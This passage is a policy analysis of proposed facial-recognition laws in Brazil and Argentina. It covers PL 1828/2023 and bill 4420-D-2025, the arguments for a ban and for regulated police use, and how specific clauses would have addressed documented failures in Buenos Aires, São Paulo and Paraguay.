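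Deputies moved more quickly on a narrower bill, PL 1828/2023. In July 2026 its draft allowed facial recognition in streets, public buildings and trains, and in bus, rail and metro stations, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial* (2026). The Senate recorded receiving the bill from the Chamber on 1 September, and it was then waiting for referral (Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (2023)). The Chamber must therefore have approved it in between, perhaps with changes.

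The July draft prohibited "mass surveillance". If scanning everyone in a metro station counts as mass surveillance, the prohibition cancels the permission to put the cameras there. Judges would probably interpret the term more narrowly, such as recording the movements of the whole population, but then the prohibition would not restrict an ordinary search for fugitives.

Under the draft, police could search for a missing person only after a relative or an authority made a formal request. The search would have a time limit, and auditors could check it. The Chamber's summary mentions no similar conditions for fugitives, for whom police search far more often. If both bills became law, courts would have to reconcile a ban on live recognition that has exceptions with a law that allows it within limits.

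### Argentina's audit bill

Argentina's bill 4420-D-2025 is largely a response to the ruling against the Buenos Aires system. In the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Proyecto de ley sobre el uso de tecnologías de reconocimiento facial*, the bill's sponsor, deputy Martín Yeza, and 13 co-signers argue that the ruling condemned how the City introduced the system, not the technology, and that their bill supplies the missing safeguards.

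The bill defines an algorithmic audit as an independent technical evaluation of a system's workings, accuracy, biases and compliance with the rules. This is much broader than a black-box audit, which could not check whether the police had a warrant for each face on the list. Every system would need an audit before launch and periodically afterwards, and the results would be public except where they could endanger national security or an open investigation.

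Agencies would need an impact assessment and prior authorisation from the Agencia de Acceso a la Información Pública, the national body for data protection and access to information. A trained person would have to verify each match before anyone acted on it. The system would have to keep an unalterable log of every operation for at least five years, recording the operator, time, purpose, result, confidence level and legal authority.

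Vendors would have to hand over documentation on the software's design, training data, settings and performance, and could not use trade secrecy to block an audit or hide errors. Auditors could also read the source code of critical algorithms "when technically feasible". That condition is a weak point, because a reseller like Danaide could say it does not have the code.

#### Whom the bill would bind

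The bill would bind national agencies and their vendors. It would apply to provinces and the City of Buenos Aires only if they opted in, so the system that inspired the bill could have stayed outside it. The similar systems that Yeza and the co-signers list in Mendoza, Salta and Córdoba could also stay out. The law's most certain effect would be on the national security ministry and the Federal Police, including their use of Clearview. Existing systems would have a year to adapt after the law took effect.

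The list of permitted purposes is also long. It includes arrest warrants, missing people, and the "prevention and investigation" of crimes in eight titles of the penal code. One of these titles includes obstructing traffic, an offence that prosecutors use against people who block roads in protest. The bill requires a judge's approval for criminal investigations, or within 24 hours in an emergency, but it does not mention approval for prevention. Police might therefore argue that they could scan a road blockade without asking a judge. The bill's ban on indiscriminate mass surveillance might stop them, but, like the Brazilian draft, the bill does not define the term.

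An Argentine bill lapses if neither chamber passes it in the parliamentary year in which deputies file it or in the next one. This bill will lapse at the end of February 2027 unless one chamber passes it by then.

### The case for a ban

Amnesty International and the Brazilian campaign Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("Get my face out of your sights") want to ban facial recognition in public places. Their main argument applies even if the software makes no mistakes. To find one fugitive, a live system has to measure the face of everyone who passes, and the police have no reason to suspect almost any of them. At the 2019 Micareta festival in Bahia, the cameras captured more than 86,000 faces for every arrest. Transparência Brasil calls this a collective "penalty of suspicion" that conflicts with the presumption of innocence.

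A system like São Paulo's searches for everyone on its watch list at once and can keep images of people who are not on it for weeks. An officer who stands in a station with photographs of wanted people also looks at everyone, but can remember only a few of the photographs and soon forgets the other faces. A law could remove much of this difference by requiring the immediate deletion of every face that does not match. The cameras would remain, though, and a later government could change the deletion rule or the watch list without installing anything new.

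The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the comparison itself wrongs people and partly about how far to trust the institutions in charge. On trust, the evidence from Buenos Aires favours a ban. The rules limited the system to people in the national warrant database, but someone loaded at least 84 people who were not in it, and most of the bodies that should have noticed were missing or inactive. A ban is also simpler to enforce, because an inspector who finds live recognition running does not need to work out whether each search was lawful.

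Campaigners add arguments about discrimination and cost. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024) and allied groups objected that an early draft of the AI bill ignored harm already done to marginalised people. Transparência Brasil describes a woman in Sergipe whom the system mistook for someone else twice at the same event. Repeated errors like this are to be expected, since a person who looks like someone on the list will still look like them at the next camera. The group also says that errors systematically target Black people. The British tests make that plausible, but no police force in Brazil has published the false alert rates needed to check it.

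O Panóptico, the monitoring project, calculates that the R$600 million Bahia has spent would buy 1,500 ambulances. The challenge is fair, because Bahia's government has never measured whether its cameras reduce crime. In the same statement, O Panóptico reports that newly founded companies in Goiás with no evident expertise won contracts worth millions of reais, usually without a competitive tender.

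The campaign has also worked for measures short of a ban. By signing the December 2025 statement, it asked Ribeiro for controls and limits. This is sensible if it expects to lose the vote on a ban, since an AI law with some rules for police cameras would be better for it than one with none.

### The case for regulated use

Judges issue arrest warrants for police to carry out. Some of the people on the watch lists are wanted for murder or rape, and their victims also have rights. If police cannot use cameras, they have to find these people in other ways, some of which are also intrusive. In central Rio, patrols stopped far more people per fugitive caught than officers acting on camera alerts did, even allowing for the patrols' other purposes.

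A ban would also leave errors in the warrant database uncorrected. An officer who checks someone's identity number at a roadblock sees the same cancelled warrant that triggers a camera alert in São Paulo. The cameras bring up such errors more often and more publicly, which may put pressure on the courts to correct the database.

Caeiro sets out both positions in the 2022 Chatham House paper and finds the arguments for a ban compelling, particularly the risk of deepening Latin America's existing inequalities. Caeiro nevertheless recommends stronger safeguards where police already use the technology, arguing that safeguards are better and more likely than continued use without them. This argument supports safeguards over the present situation, but not over a ban. At the time, Caeiro did not think bans were up for debate in the region. Two years later Brazil's Senate passed one, with exceptions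 that left little prohibited.

The paper also proposes forbidden uses, or "no-go" zones, such as the indiscriminate live recognition that Buenos Aires ran until 2022. By that standard, lawmakers would have to reject a citywide search for everyone with a warrant, which Brazil's exception allows. On this point, Caeiro is closer to the campaigners than to Ribeiro. A law that followed the paper might allow live recognition for a few hours at a named place, to find people wanted for listed serious crimes. Police would lose most of the arrests that São Paulo displays on its electronic panel, but fewer of those that matter most to public safety.

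### What the clauses would have prevented

The table shows how Brazil's warrant exception and two of the Argentine clauses would have applied to failures that courts, researchers and the authorities themselves have documented, if each clause had been in force at the time and had covered the agency concerned.

| Documented failure | Brazil: live recognition only for warrants and other listed purposes | Argentina: unalterable log of every operation | Argentina: no trade secrecy against audits |
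|---|---|---|---|
| Buenos Aires loaded people without a warrant | Forbids it, but does not expose it | Exposes it and identifies the user | No effect |
| São Paulo stopped people over invalid warrants | No effect | Helps to trace the error afterwards | No effect |
| The Buenos Aires contractor could not explain its software | No effect | No effect | Makes an audit possible, if the developer cooperates |
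| Paraguay refused to disclose its error rates | No effect | Preserves some of the data | Stops vendors, but not police, from hiding them |

Brazil's clause would have added little in Buenos Aires, which already had a similar rule. The Argentine log would have helped much more if each account had belonged to one person and someone outside the police had read the entries.

The clause on trade secrets would have mattered most before the purchase. If the City had needed a full audit before launch, it would have learned in early 2019 that its supplier could not explain the software, when it could still choose another supplier. The clause does not make contracts public, so to cover secret purchases like those in Paraguay, a law would also have to require agencies to publish each contract, including any for donated licences like those the US embassy sought for Colombia's police.

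The bill's biggest omission is that no article requires anyone to check for invalid warrants, although Yeza and the co-signers name the faulty warrant database among the main problems in Buenos Aires. The audits they propose would cover accuracy, bias, purpose and security, all of which an auditor could examine without checking court records. A clause to address this problem would require the court that issued a warrant to confirm it before the person's face goes on the watch list and again every few months. It would also require the police to delete any entry that the court does not confirm.
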